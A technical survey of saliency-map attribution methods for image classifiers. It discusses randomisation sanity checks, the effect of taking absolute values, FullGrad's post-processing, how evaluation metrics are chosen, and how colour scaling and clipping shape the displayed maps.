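|---|---|---|
| Trained and random network, absolute values | all | close to 1 |
| Trained and random network, signs kept | all | falls to 0 |
| Trained and random network, absolute values | non-black only | levels off near 0.4 |
| Image times two random vectors, absolute values | non-black only | 0.424 |

Leaving out the black pixels made the correlation drop sharply as soon as the output layer was randomised. It did not fall to 0, for the reason shown in the last row.

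### What the image contributes

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's brightness x by an average gradient. In a random network, that average is close to a random number u, so the map is roughly x · u. A second random network gives roughly x · v, where v is unrelated to u, but both maps contain the same factor x.

With the signs kept, the shared factor does not make the maps correlated. If u and v are independent of each other and of x, and average to zero, the covariance of the two maps is

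Cov(xu, xv) = E[x²] · E[u] · E[v] = 0

where E stands for the average. A bright pixel tends to have a large score in both maps, but the signs agree only half the time. Absolute values remove that disagreement. If u and v have the same distribution, the covariance becomes

Cov(|xu|, |xv|) = (E[x²] − E[|x|]²) · E[|u|]²

The term in brackets is the variance of |x|. The absolute maps are therefore correlated whenever the brightness varies across the image.

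For example, suppose |x| is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both random factors follow a standard normal distribution. Then E[|x|] = 1/2, E[x²] = 1/3 and E[|u|]² = 2/π. The covariance is (1/3 − 1/4) · 2/π, or about 0.053, and each map's variance is 1/3 − (1/4) · 2/π, or about 0.174. Their ratio is the linear (Pearson) correlation, about 0.30.

Under the same assumptions, the Spearman correlation is about 0.4, close to the 0.424 that Sundararajan and Taly found by simulation. Their digits have a different spread of brightness from the one assumed here, which could explain the small gap. Most of the similarity that remains after removing the black pixels can therefore be explained without learned features or architecture.

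If |x| is the same everywhere, its variance is 0 and the correlation disappears. A plain gradient map is not multiplied by x, so two random gradient maps should be unrelated even after taking absolute values, though in practice the architecture can give them some common structure.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that the input factor carries the image's structure into the map regardless of the weights. They ran the checks on text too, where the conclusions from images did not directly apply.

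The signed correlation of 0 is limited evidence for Integrated Gradients, because two different random networks would also give 0 in this model, although neither has learned anything. The result shows that the signs depend on the weights, but not that they reflect what the network learned. Sundararajan and Taly wrote that they were not showing the method to be trustworthy.

They also reported that as the weights became random, the network's score for the original label fell and, because of completeness, the sum of the attributions fell with it, approaching 0. The correlation can't detect this loss of magnitude, and scaling each picture to its own range hides it.

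### The fuller study

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, published later in 2018, replaced the workshop paper and was meant to answer the reply's objections. Adebayo and colleagues added Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and reset Inception v3 in 17 steps. They reported the rank correlation with and without absolute values.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, as in the reply, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high. The outline of a bird remained visible even after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues described this as a split between visual perception and numerical ranking.

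Their verdict on the methods also became more specific. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, although Grad-CAM's coarse grid affects its similarity scores. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient × input passed depended on the measure.

By this point the two groups agreed on the main numbers and largely on their cause. In their own experiment, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by different random vectors and found that the structure of the image dominated the result, especially when most of the image was empty. The two groups still disagreed about how much this matters to a person looking at the map.

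Sundararajan and Taly blamed the display, arguing that viewers can see the difference between the trained and random networks' maps if they can see the signs of the scores. They drew positive and negative scores in separate colour channels and pointed out that parts of a handwritten 8 changed sign as the network became random. Whole strokes had the same sign in the trained network's maps, while the random network's maps looked disjointed.

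A second test by Adebayo and colleagues gave evidence that keeping the signs might not be enough. They trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Such networks do no better than chance on new images. Their signed maps looked different from those of networks trained on the true labels, but the digit was still clearly visible, and the researchers warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

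They also used two measures of visual similarity to compare the ImageNet maps, without taking absolute values. One was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The other was the correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of edges. Integrated Gradients maps from before and after randomisation were still similar on both measures, so absolute values can't be the only reason for the resemblance.

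Neither measure is a clean substitute for a human viewer, however. HOG records edges, and the edge of a bird stays in place when the scores inside it change sign. SSIM has a problem with patches where both maps are nearly constant. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A common choice for maps that run from −1 to 1 is C = 0.0036. Two unrelated patches with standard deviations of 0.2 then get a value of 0.04, but two unrelated patches with standard deviations of 0.02 get 0.82. If a few extreme pixels set the scale of a map, most patches are of the second kind. SSIM can therefore reward shared emptiness, much as the rank correlation of absolute values does.

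Adebayo and colleagues checked their measures against noise by comparing Integrated Gradients maps with random Gaussian masks. All four measures were close to 0, and the rank correlation of absolute values was 0.0006, which shows that the measures are not high for every pair of maps. But Gaussian noise has no black background and no factor in common with the image, so this check could not reveal either of the mechanisms in the reply. The product of the image and a random vector is a better control for Integrated Gradients, and it gives 0.424.

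Neither group asked people to tell maps of trained networks from maps of random ones. Adebayo and colleagues noted that measuring human visual perception was still an active area of research. Sundararajan and Taly conceded that people look at pictures rather than numbers, and that researchers still needed to study how viewers interpret the difference between the two kinds of map.

### Noise and preserved activations

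Other researchers later used the test to rank attribution methods, treating the method whose maps changed most as the best. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argued against this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They agreed with the reply that absolute values may have skewed the original results for methods whose signs carry meaning, but their other objections apply even when the signs are kept.

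They began with a conflict between two tests. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with a blurred copy and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backprop clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on this test, although it does poorly on the randomisation test. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time.

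One reason for the conflict is that noisy maps score well on randomisation tests. If a method ignores the network and returns fresh random numbers every time, its maps before and after randomisation are unrelated, and their expected rank correlation is 0. Binder and colleagues prove that no method can have a lower expected correlation unless its maps become negatively correlated, and they prove a similar result for SSIM. Since gradients in deep networks resemble noise, a noisy gradient map can look more sensitive to training than a smoother map that describes the network better.

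The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the computation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on that patch. A faithful map should give the grass a score near zero both before and after randomisation. In an experiment with VGG-16, Binder and colleagues kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomised the rest. The LRP maps still gave low scores to grass, skin and the surface of a lake.

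Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues compare the contributions of two groups of activations to a neuron whose weights are random and centred on zero. Suppose the groups are equally large, but every activation in one is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, then by their theorem the chance that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is at most about 3 per cent. The regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually stand out in the map, whatever the weights above them.

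Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because their skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores, and the map hardly changed. A method that produced a completely different map in this case would misrepresent the network.

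They also object to dividing each map by its largest absolute value before measuring distances, because that value depends on a single pixel and varies a great deal from map to map. They instead divide by the square root of the mean squared score, which takes every pixel into account and leaves zero at zero. This change affects SSIM and squared differences but not rank correlation.

They conclude that the test should give only a yes-or-no answer on whether randomisation affects the map at all. They suggest counting only pixels to which the intact lower layers respond, and excluding the part of a map that comes through skip connections. The first suggestion extends the reply's removal of black pixels to all pixels that can't receive a nonzero score. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat the test as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass it and still be useless for a practical task.

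### How later studies handle the sign

Recent studies still differ on whether to keep the signs, and some use different sign conventions for different methods in the same table. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) reset the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps from before and after on ImageNet images, using a signed Spearman correlation, HOG and SSIM. Lower values mean the map changed more.

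| Method | Signed Spearman | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.353 |
| Gradient × input | 0.082 | 0.313 | 0.621 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.584 |

The gradient changed least by rank correlation and most by the other two measures. Its rank correlation is probably high because Zimmermann and Loho ran these methods with the default settings of the software library Captum, which make its gradient function return absolute values. If so, the rank correlation column compares an absolute gradient map with signed maps from the other two methods, which reverses the advantage the gradient had over Integrated Gradients in 2018.

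*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tests a new image classifier using what it calls the absolute rank correlation. The term could mean two calculations. The first takes the absolute values of the scores and then correlates the maps, as in the 2018 workshop paper. The second correlates the signed maps and then drops the sign of the result. For an image multiplied by two random vectors, the first gives about 0.4 and the second gives 0.

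*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) ran the cascading test on a vision transformer, among other networks. After full randomisation, the maps from an LRP method still had a rank correlation (|ρ|) of 0.454 with the original maps, the highest of any method. The study also compared the routes by which scores travel back through the network, and found that they differed between the trained and the randomised network about as much as between two random networks. A similar map therefore doesn't prove that the calculation behind it stayed the same, although anyone who sees only the map still can't tell the networks apart.

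Cosine similarity can also be misleading for maps without negative values. It divides the dot product of two maps by the product of their lengths, so it is high whenever all scores are positive and similar in size, whatever their order. For example, the maps (5, 6, 7) and (7, 6, 5) have a cosine of 0.96 and a rank correlation of −1. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) used this measure to test the built-in explanations of a medical image classifier. After full randomisation, the cosine was still 0.963, but the rank correlation was negative and the top tenths of the two maps overlapped no more than chance would predict.

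The most careful recent version of the test is in *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026), which applied signed Integrated Gradients to a weather-forecasting network. The network predicts variables such as temperature and rainfall from about 4.8 million inputs. A prediction for one place depends mainly on conditions nearby, so nearly all the scores are close to zero. Lucatelli and colleagues chose the Pearson correlation because the near-zero scores would raise the Spearman correlation "in a meaningless way".

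Pearson's correlation reduces the shared-zeros effect but does not remove it. If 80 per cent of the pixels in two absolute maps are shared zeros and the rest are absolute values of independent standard normal numbers, the maps have a Spearman correlation of 0.98 and a Pearson correlation of 0.58. Both correlations are 0 if the numbers keep their signs, since positive and negative values are then equally common.

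Lucatelli and colleagues also added controls that the 2018 studies lacked. They randomised the network with five different seeds and compared the resulting maps with one another and with the trained network's map. The random networks' maps always resembled each other more than they resembled the trained network's. This is better evidence for Integrated Gradients than a low correlation alone, because noise would give equally low correlations in both comparisons. In another control, they found almost no correlation between the spatial patterns of the maps and the input, so in this case the maps were not simply reproductions of it.

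## FullGrad: post-processing as part of the method

Researchers usually take absolute values after an attribution method has produced its map, but FullGrad takes them while producing it. It computes a small map for every channel of a convolutional network, takes absolute values, rescales and enlarges each map, and then adds the maps together. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) derives the small maps from an exact formula for the network's output, although the post-processing makes the final map inexact.

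### An exact formula for the output

The formula applies to ReLU networks. Take one with a single input and a single hidden neuron:

f(x) = 2 · max(0, 3x − 1) + 0.5

At x = 1 the output is 4.5. The gradient is 6, so gradient × input gives 6, which is 1.5 too much. The network's two constants, known as biases, account for the difference. The inner bias, −1, has a gradient of 2 and contributes −2. The outer bias, 0.5, has a gradient of 1 and contributes 0.5. The three terms add up to 6 − 2 + 0.5 = 4.5.

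The same holds for a ReLU network of any size, because doubling the input and all the biases doubles the output. When a function scales in this way, multiplying each variable by its derivative and adding the products gives the value of the function:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

The first sum is gradient × input, and the second adds a gradient × bias term for every neuron. In a published review, a NeurIPS 2019 reviewer pointed out that earlier work had already treated biases as extra inputs to make gradient × input complete. The reviewer found more novelty in how Srinivas and Fleuret extended the idea to other networks. For a curved activation function, they define an "implicit bias" as the output minus gradient × input, so the sum is exact by definition. If y = x², for example, gradient × input is 2x² and the implicit bias is −x².

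Batch normalisation, which shifts and scales each channel using averages recorded during training, also adds implicit biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

The bias terms also account for the output of functions that have levelled off, such as 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, the example that motivated Integrated Gradients. The full formula needs no baseline, but it assigns the entire output of 1 to the outer bias and none to the input.

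### From thousands of terms to one map

A convolutional layer uses the same bias at every position in a channel, but the gradient varies with position. Multiplying the two gives a grid of scores for each channel, and FullGrad combines these grids into one map:

S(x) = ψ(x ⊙ ∇f(x)) + Σₗ Σ_c ψ(B_l,c)

Here ⊙ multiplies two grids cell by cell, and B_l,c is the gradient × bias grid for channel c of layer l. The function ψ is the post-processing:

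ψ(·) = bilinearUpsample(rescale(abs(·)))

Without ψ, the cells of all the grids and the biases of the fully connected layers together add up to the class score. FullGrad leaves those biases out of the map because they have no position in the image. Each of the three operations in ψ also changes the sum.

The absolute value stops opposing terms from cancelling. Suppose f(x) = max(0, x − 10) and x = 10.01. The input term is 10.01 and the bias term is −10, which sum to the output of 0.01. Their absolute values sum to 20.01.

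Keeping the signs can mislead too. The same NeurIPS reviewer gave the example y = 10 − max(0, b − x). With b = 5 and x = 3, the input term is +3 and the term for b is −5. If both belong to the same pixel, the map shows −2 there, although raising x raises y. The reviewer suspected this was why Srinivas and Fleuret took absolute values. Another reviewer assumed they had added signed maps and thought this "would make most sense".

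The next operation, rescaling, min-max normalises each channel separately. Suppose an image has two pixels, with scores of (0, 10) in one channel and (0.01, 0) in another. The raw scores add up to (0.01, 10), so the second pixel's total is a thousand times the first's. After rescaling, the channels are (0, 1) and (1, 0), which add up to (1, 1).

Srinivas and Fleuret rescaled each channel so that the channels would "vote independently" on each location, and reported that this produced the sharpest maps. Rescaling also prevents a few very large biases from dominating the sum, but it makes a channel with almost no effect on the output count as much as one with a large effect. It equalizes only the channels' maximum values, so a channel with high values all over the image adds far more to the map than one with a single peak.

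Rescaling also hides some changes to the network. Doubling all the weights and biases of the final layer doubles the class score and every raw term but leaves the FullGrad map unchanged. Reversing their signs reverses the sign of the class score and also leaves the map unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that their decomposition responds to every parameter that affects the output, but this is true only of the raw terms.

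Bilinear upsampling brings the grids to the same size so that they can be added. It also multiplies the sum of a 14 × 14 grid by roughly 256, the number of image pixels per cell. Even a signed map without rescaling therefore doesn't add up to the class score unless each layer is divided by its number of pixels per cell.

### Equal votes favour the deeper layers

Deeper layers usually have more channels and coarser grids. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its 13 convolutional layers, and 3,072 of them are in the last six layers, where the grids measure 28 × 28 or 14 × 14. Weighting every channel equally gives these coarse layers almost three quarters of the total weight, while the input term has the weight of a single channel.

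In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Agnieszka Grabska-Barwińska objected to this emphasis on low-resolution maps. She added up the channels of each layer before applying ψ, which gives every layer equal weight. The software library keras_explainable instead applies ψ's absolute value and rescaling to each channel, averages the channels within a layer, and then enlarges and adds the layers.

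To see how much the rule matters, suppose an image has two pixels and a network has two layers with grids of the same size. The first layer has one channel with the scores (0, 10). The second has three channels with the scores (4, 1), (−4, 1) and (1, 0).

| Rule | Left pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Add all raw scores | 1 | 12 |
| Apply ψ to each channel, then add (FullGrad) | 3 | 1 |
| Apply ψ to each channel, average within layers, then add | 1 | 1 |
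| Add raw scores within layers, apply ψ to each layer, then add | 0 | 2 |

The left pixel ranks first under one rule, ties under another and ranks last under the other two. All four rules start from the same scores, and the last three use the same absolute value and rescaling.

### Why a single map has to give something up

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no choice of ψ can preserve both of two properties a user might want. One is completeness, which they define more broadly than usual. They call a map complete if a fixed rule, the same for every network, can recover the output from the map and the image.

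The other property is weak dependence on inputs. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions, and within each region it computes a linear function w · x + b. A map has weak dependence if w and b alone determine it, so all images in a region get the same map. The plain gradient has this property, since it equals w throughout the region.

The proof is a counting argument. For an image with D pixels, the linear function has D weights and one bias, while the map has only D values, so different functions must share a map. With one pixel, for instance, 2x + 1 and 2x + 3 both have a gradient of 2, so the output cannot be computed from x and the gradient alone.

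The count alone is not enough, because two numbers can be packed into one by interleaving their digits. The argument works if the map must also change continuously with the weights and biases, which is a reasonable demand. Networks without biases are an exception, since the gradient and the image are enough to recover the output.

A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the definition of completeness was too loose, because the rule could be the network itself. The published definition excludes this by requiring the same rule for all networks.

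Integrated Gradients is complete, so by this result it can't have weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrated this with a function of two inputs, but the reviewer noted that it has jumps, which a ReLU network cannot have. A continuous function shows the same effect:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₂ + max(0, 3x₁ − 3)

Wherever x₁ is above 1, the gradient is (3, 2), so the output is more sensitive to x₁ than to x₂. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the scores (3, 4) at the point (2, 2) and (9, 8) at (4, 4). It therefore ranks x₂ first at (2, 2) and x₁ first at (4, 4), even though both points lie in the same linear region.

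The reviewer who raised the sign problem doubted that weak dependence is desirable, because a map with this property can change abruptly between two nearly identical images. In the earlier example, max(0, x − 10), the gradient jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes 10, while the output barely changes.

FullGrad's map still has one value per pixel, so the theorem applies to it whatever ψ is. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that every ψ favours some properties over others, but their own choice satisfies neither completeness nor weak dependence. Rescaling makes it impossible to recover the output, and the factor x in the first term makes the map vary within a region. Dropping that factor would restore weak dependence.

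Later results put other limits on explanations of this kind. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), which Srinivas co-wrote, considers explanations that approximate a network near one input with a simpler model. If no linear function fits the network everywhere, a linear explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood of the input must fail in another. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) conjectures that such explanations can be useful for all inputs only if the function is already simple. Neither result depends on post-processing, so a better ψ would not avoid these limits.

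### Two tests on digits, with opposite results

With the default ψ, FullGrad did best in both of the paper's main tests. The first removed the least important pixels from ImageNet photographs and measured how much a VGG-16 network's output changed. Srinivas and Fleuret started with the least important pixels because blacking out the most important ones had made several methods look no better than random. The second was the remove-and-retrain test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. Removing the pixels chosen by FullGrad lowered accuracy more than removing those chosen by Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad-Squared.

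The reviewer who had raised the sign problem asked whether FullGrad could still tell classes apart without signs, and suggested a test in which a map guides the conversion of one handwritten digit into another. The authors got good results on this test, but with a different ψ. The reviewer raised the score on the understanding that the authors would report how post-processing affected the outcome. Their supplement reports this for MNIST, with and without absolute values.

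The digit test removes pixels that count for "8" and against "3", and measures how far the network's log-odds shift towards "3". The other test removes the least important pixels and measures the relative change in output. Its settings of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are presumably the shares of pixels removed.

| Map | 8 into 3 (higher is better) | Removal at 0.5 (lower is better) | Removal at 0.7 | Removal at 0.9 |
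|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 ± 8.21 | 0.82 ± 0.28 | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 1.12 ± 0.42 |
| Gradient | 11.92 ± 17.99 | 0.29 ± 0.22 | 0.52 ± 0.27 | 0.88 ± 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.81 ± 20.11 | 0 ± 0 | 0.004 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.33 |
| FullGrad, absolute values | 8.26 ± 21.44 | 0.06 ± 0.13 | 0.08 ± 0.11 | 0.55 ± 0.30 |
| FullGrad, signs kept | 12.93 ± 18.20 | 0.19 ± 0.19 | 0.34 ± 0.23 | 0.63 ± 0.27 |

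FullGrad has the best average in the digit test when it keeps the signs, but falls below the plain gradient when it doesn't. In the removal test, absolute values do better than signed ones at every setting.

Each result follows from the design of the test. To turn an 8 into a 3, the experimenter needs to find pixels with opposite effects on the two classes. Suppose a pixel scores +5 for "8" and −5 for "3". Subtracting the second map from the first gives 10 with signs and 0 with absolute values, so with absolute values the most useful kind of pixel looks the same as one that affects neither class.

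The removal test should remove pixels whose scores are close to zero. A signed ranking puts strong negative evidence at the bottom, so it can do badly on this test even when every score is correct. In the five-pixel image with scores of −6, −1, 0, 2 and 4, removing the two pixels with the lowest signed scores, −6 and −1, changes the output by 7 if the scores are exact. Ranking by absolute value removes the pixels with scores of 0 and −1 instead, which changes the output by only 1.

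Integrated Gradients also gets near-perfect results for another reason, which is that the black pixels, about 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image, all have an attribution of 0, and the test replaces removed pixels with black. If the ranking used absolute values, removing half of the pixels would replace black with black, which would explain the score of exactly 0. The change becomes substantial only at 0.9, when some of the digit must be removed. Srinivas and Fleuret likewise suspected that the black-and-white images suited the method.

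The spreads in the digit test are much wider than the differences between methods. If they are standard deviations over images and the results for the two maps are independent, the gap between 12.93 and 8.26 would reach two standard errors with about 145 images, and the gap between 12.93 and the plain gradient's 11.92 with about 2,600. For the removal test at 0.7, four images would be enough. The supplement doesn't give the number of images, but the evidence that absolute values help in the removal test is still fairly strong. FullGrad's lead over the gradient in the digit test may be due to chance.

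Both versions of FullGrad in the table leave out the rescaling step of the default ψ, so the comparison isolates the effect of the absolute value. Srinivas and Fleuret write that the removal test worked much better without rescaling on MNIST, but not on ImageNet or CIFAR-100. They give no figures, so rescaling, which gives all channels equal weight, is the step with the least published evidence.

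### Choosing ψ by the score it gets

Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to define the metrics that matter most for their application and data with experts in the field, and to choose the post-processing according to those metrics. This makes sense when a metric measures something that someone wants to know. Someone who wants to know which strokes distinguish an 8 from a 3 needs signs, while finding the parts of an image the network could do without requires magnitudes. The signed map and the magnitude map can therefore differ for the same network without either being wrong.

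Choosing ψ to suit a metric is a problem when the same metric is then used to compare methods. Srinivas and Fleuret write that their default ψ suits the removal and retraining tests, and that performance on both dropped when they kept the signs and skipped the rescaling. FullGrad's lead in those tests is therefore partly a result of choosing a suitable ψ. To show that FullGrad's scores describe the network better than Grad-CAM's, one would have to choose Grad-CAM's post-processing in the same way, or choose ψ on one test and compare the methods on another.

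Researchers can also end up judging a metric by how it scores post-processing. Huang and Liu tested two ways of processing gradients on pictures of skin lesions. Both improved scores on the deletion test and on Huang and Liu's own measure, but barely changed scores on the insertion test. They concluded that the insertion test was less sensitive. It's equally possible that the other two tests overrated the change, and we can't tell which is right without an independent standard.

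Srinivas and Fleuret wrote that if an unambiguous metric existed, the best strategy would be to optimise it directly instead of using saliency maps. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) did this for the insertion and deletion tests in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They trained a second network to score each pixel from the classifier's internal activations. In each training step, they kept a random number of the top-scoring pixels, replaced the rest with black, blur or noise, and rewarded the second network if the classifier still gave its original answer a high probability.

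On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, the trained maps had the highest average difference between the insertion and deletion scores, 0.494. RISE reached 0.422 and Integrated Gradients 0.374. Even with direct optimisation, though, the trained maps came fifth on VGG-16, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues think this is because their network predicts each map in one pass, while most of the other methods work on the classifier's output for each new image.

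Their maps also did well on measures they had not been optimised for. They changed least under small changes to the image, and they changed almost completely when the classifier's weights were randomised, with a rank correlation of 0.051. On a third measure, the smallest share of pixels whose removal changes the predicted class, they scored 0.168 for a ResNet-50, against 0.242 for RISE. This result is weaker support because the measure is itself a pixel-removal test.

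A map trained this way only ranks pixels. As Møller and colleagues point out, its values don't measure how much each pixel changes the output, so adding them up or cutting them off at a fraction of the maximum has no clear meaning. Even the ranking depends on the assumption that the best set of k pixels is always part of the best set of k + 1. A network that responds weakly to pixel A alone but strongly to B and C together would violate this assumption. No single order would then be best for every number of pixels, so optimizing the metric would produce a compromise between them.

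### Completeness in later versions

Grabska-Barwińska tested whether completeness makes maps better. She gradually reduced all the biases of a ResNet-50 to zero while retraining it, and the network kept more than 99 per cent of its performance. Without biases, gradient × activation adds up to the class score at every layer. In the original network, the sum at many layers was negative even though the class score was positive.

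Grabska-Barwińska judged the maps by removing the least important pixels until the predicted class changed, and compared the result with that for a map from a different image. Signed maps from the bias-free network were clearly better in all but the top two layers and the input. The maps of absolute values improved much less, and the best ones, from the top two layers, did not improve at all. She concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability. Her results suggest more narrowly that completeness mostly improves the signs, and that a ψ with an absolute value discards that improvement.

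She also questioned whether the biases explained FullGrad's success. In VGG-16, maps of gradient × activation beat maps of gradient × bias at every layer, and combining just the top three activation maps beat her per-layer version of FullGrad. She credited FullGrad's good results to combining many layers. The reference code, Idiap's *Full-Gradient Saliency Maps*, includes a variant called Simple FullGrad that omits the biases and does not satisfy completeness.

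In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) instead tried to restore completeness where it fails. They define FullGrad as the signed sum, with no ψ, and do not count implicit biases for curved functions. By this definition, ReLU networks are complete but transformers are not. The terms add up to twice the output when a transformer multiplies two complete parts, and to almost zero when it normalises a layer's values by dividing by their standard deviation.

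Their correction treats some factors, such as the standard deviation, as constants when computing the gradient, and leaves the network's output unchanged. They applied it to FullGrad+, a version that also adds gradient × activation maps from every layer. In an ImageNet test that deletes the most important parts first, the correction raised FullGrad+'s score from 44.2 to 63.1, where higher is better and a random order scores 26.5. It helped gradient × input much less, and on X-ray images it lowered that method's score from 25.5 to 21.6. Since the correction also changes the gradients, the gains can't be attributed to completeness alone.

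Yang and colleagues kept FullGrad's signs in their main comparison on planted triggers because, they argued, its original scores are complete. This is true of the raw terms, but the team interpolated its FullGrad maps, so these maps too would add up to the class score only if they were corrected for the size of each grid and included the fully connected layers' biases.

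## Fixed colour ranges and clipped outliers: what the displayed map hides

The last step in displaying an attribution map is to turn its scores into colours. An ordinary screen has 256 levels of brightness for each of red, green and blue, so the software must set which score gets the brightest level, usually the largest in that map. This preserves the ranking of the pixels, but the picture doesn't show a viewer all the information in the scores.

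### A weak map can look as vivid as a strong one

Suppose a trained network gives three pixels the scores 8, 4 and 2, and a network with random weights gives them 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. Dividing each map by its own maximum turns both into 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The two pictures are then identical, although the trained network's scores are a hundred times those of the random one.

This happened in Sundararajan and Taly's randomisation test. Every picture used the full range of brightness, and only the sum of the raw scores, which they printed underneath, showed the fall towards 0.

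A sum near 0 does not prove that the individual scores are small, since 50 and −50 also add up to 0. The scores probably did shrink in this experiment, because the random weights had a standard deviation of only 0.01. Printing the largest absolute score would have shown whether they did.

Adebayo and colleagues held that losing such information does not affect how people perceive the pictures. This is true once the scale is fixed, because a rescaled picture does not show the original magnitudes. But the choice of scale affects perception. If both maps in the three-pixel example used the trained network's scale, the random network's pixels would have a brightness of at most 3 out of 255 and look black.

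*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends a shared scale for a set of maps. It shows one map divided by each of four numbers: the maximum and 99th percentile of that map, and the maximum and 99th percentile of the whole set. It favours the 99th percentile of the whole set, which keeps the maps comparable and limits the influence of extreme scores.

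If three maps share a scale and their highest scores are 10, 2 and 0.5, their brightest pixels get levels of 255, 51 and 13. The third map is then almost black, and a viewer can't see which of its pixels matter most. A shared scale makes sense only within one attribution method, because a gradient and an Integrated Gradients score have different units.

*Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) splits the anomaly score for each part of an image into components and draws a heatmap of each, using both separate and shared colour scales. Separate scales bring out faint detail, while a shared scale lets the viewer compare the components and add them up by eye to get the total.

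### What clipping reveals and what it removes

When the largest score sets the colour scale, one extreme pixel can darken the rest of the map, so Smilkov and colleagues capped scores at the 99th percentile.

Suppose a map has 100 pixels. Ninety-nine of them have scores evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the last has a score of 50. A linear scale from 0 to 255 multiplies each score by 5.1, so the ninety-nine pixels share the six darkest levels and the picture looks like a white dot on black. The 99th percentile of these scores is 1.49 if the software interpolates between the two highest scores, as many programs do. Clipping at that percentile replaces the 50 with 1.49 before scaling.

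| | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the pixel with a score of 50 | 255 | 255 |
| Brightness of the pixel with a score of 1 | 5 | 171 |
| Brightness of the pixel with a score of 0.5 | 3 | 86 |
| Extreme pixel's share of the map's total | 50% | 3% |

The ordinary pixels are now easy to tell apart, but the extreme pixel looks only one and a half times as bright as the next one, with a score 50 times as high. A viewer could not guess that it holds half of the total. In a map of 224 × 224 pixels, the top 1 per cent is about 500 pixels, and clipping gives them all the same brightness, however much their scores differ.

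Clipping at a fixed percentile works only if outliers are rare enough. If two of the 100 pixels had a score of 50, the 99th percentile would be 50, and clipping would leave the map unchanged.

The SmoothGrad display code also removes information before it clips. According to *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning* (2019), the code for unsigned maps takes absolute values, sums the three colour channels, caps the result at the 99th percentile and rescales it to between 0 and 1. A pixel with channel scores of 3, −1 and −2 therefore gets a 6 before capping, although its scores add up to 0.

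Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, measured how much of a real map disappears without clipping. They used Integrated Gradients to explain why a network had labelled a photograph "fireboat", and displayed the positive scores on a linear scale. The displayed map looked much like a picture of the 500 highest-scoring pixels alone, which held 7.7 per cent of the total magnitude. The map showed the water jets on the left, but not those on the right or the structure of the boat.

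To see three quarters of the positive total, a viewer would have to make out pixels with 1/25 of the maximum score. Their brightness is about 10 out of 255, which is hard to distinguish from black. Clipping at the 99th percentile lowered the top of the colour range from 25 times their score to 5 times, which raised their brightness to about 50. It also gave every pixel above about a fifth of the maximum the same brightness, which hid differences of up to five to one among them.

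Sundararajan and colleagues describe clipping as a trade-off between graphical integrity, which requires brightness to be proportional to the score, and coverage, which requires most of the important features to be visible. Whether the trade-off is a good one depends on how much of the total score the extreme pixels hold. In the 100-pixel example, the white dot represents half of the total, so the unclipped picture is fairly accurate. In the fireboat map, the unclipped picture hides more than nine tenths of the total.

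The fireboat seems more typical. Across 63 images and three methods (Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and Guided Backprop), about 150,000 of a million pixels were needed to account for 80 per cent of the total magnitude.

### Where zero falls on the colour scale

A scale that runs from black to a single bright colour suits maps without negative values, because black can stand for zero. Signed maps need a diverging scale, in which two colours meet at a neutral one. The neutral colour should fall on zero, but min-max normalisation doesn't ensure this.

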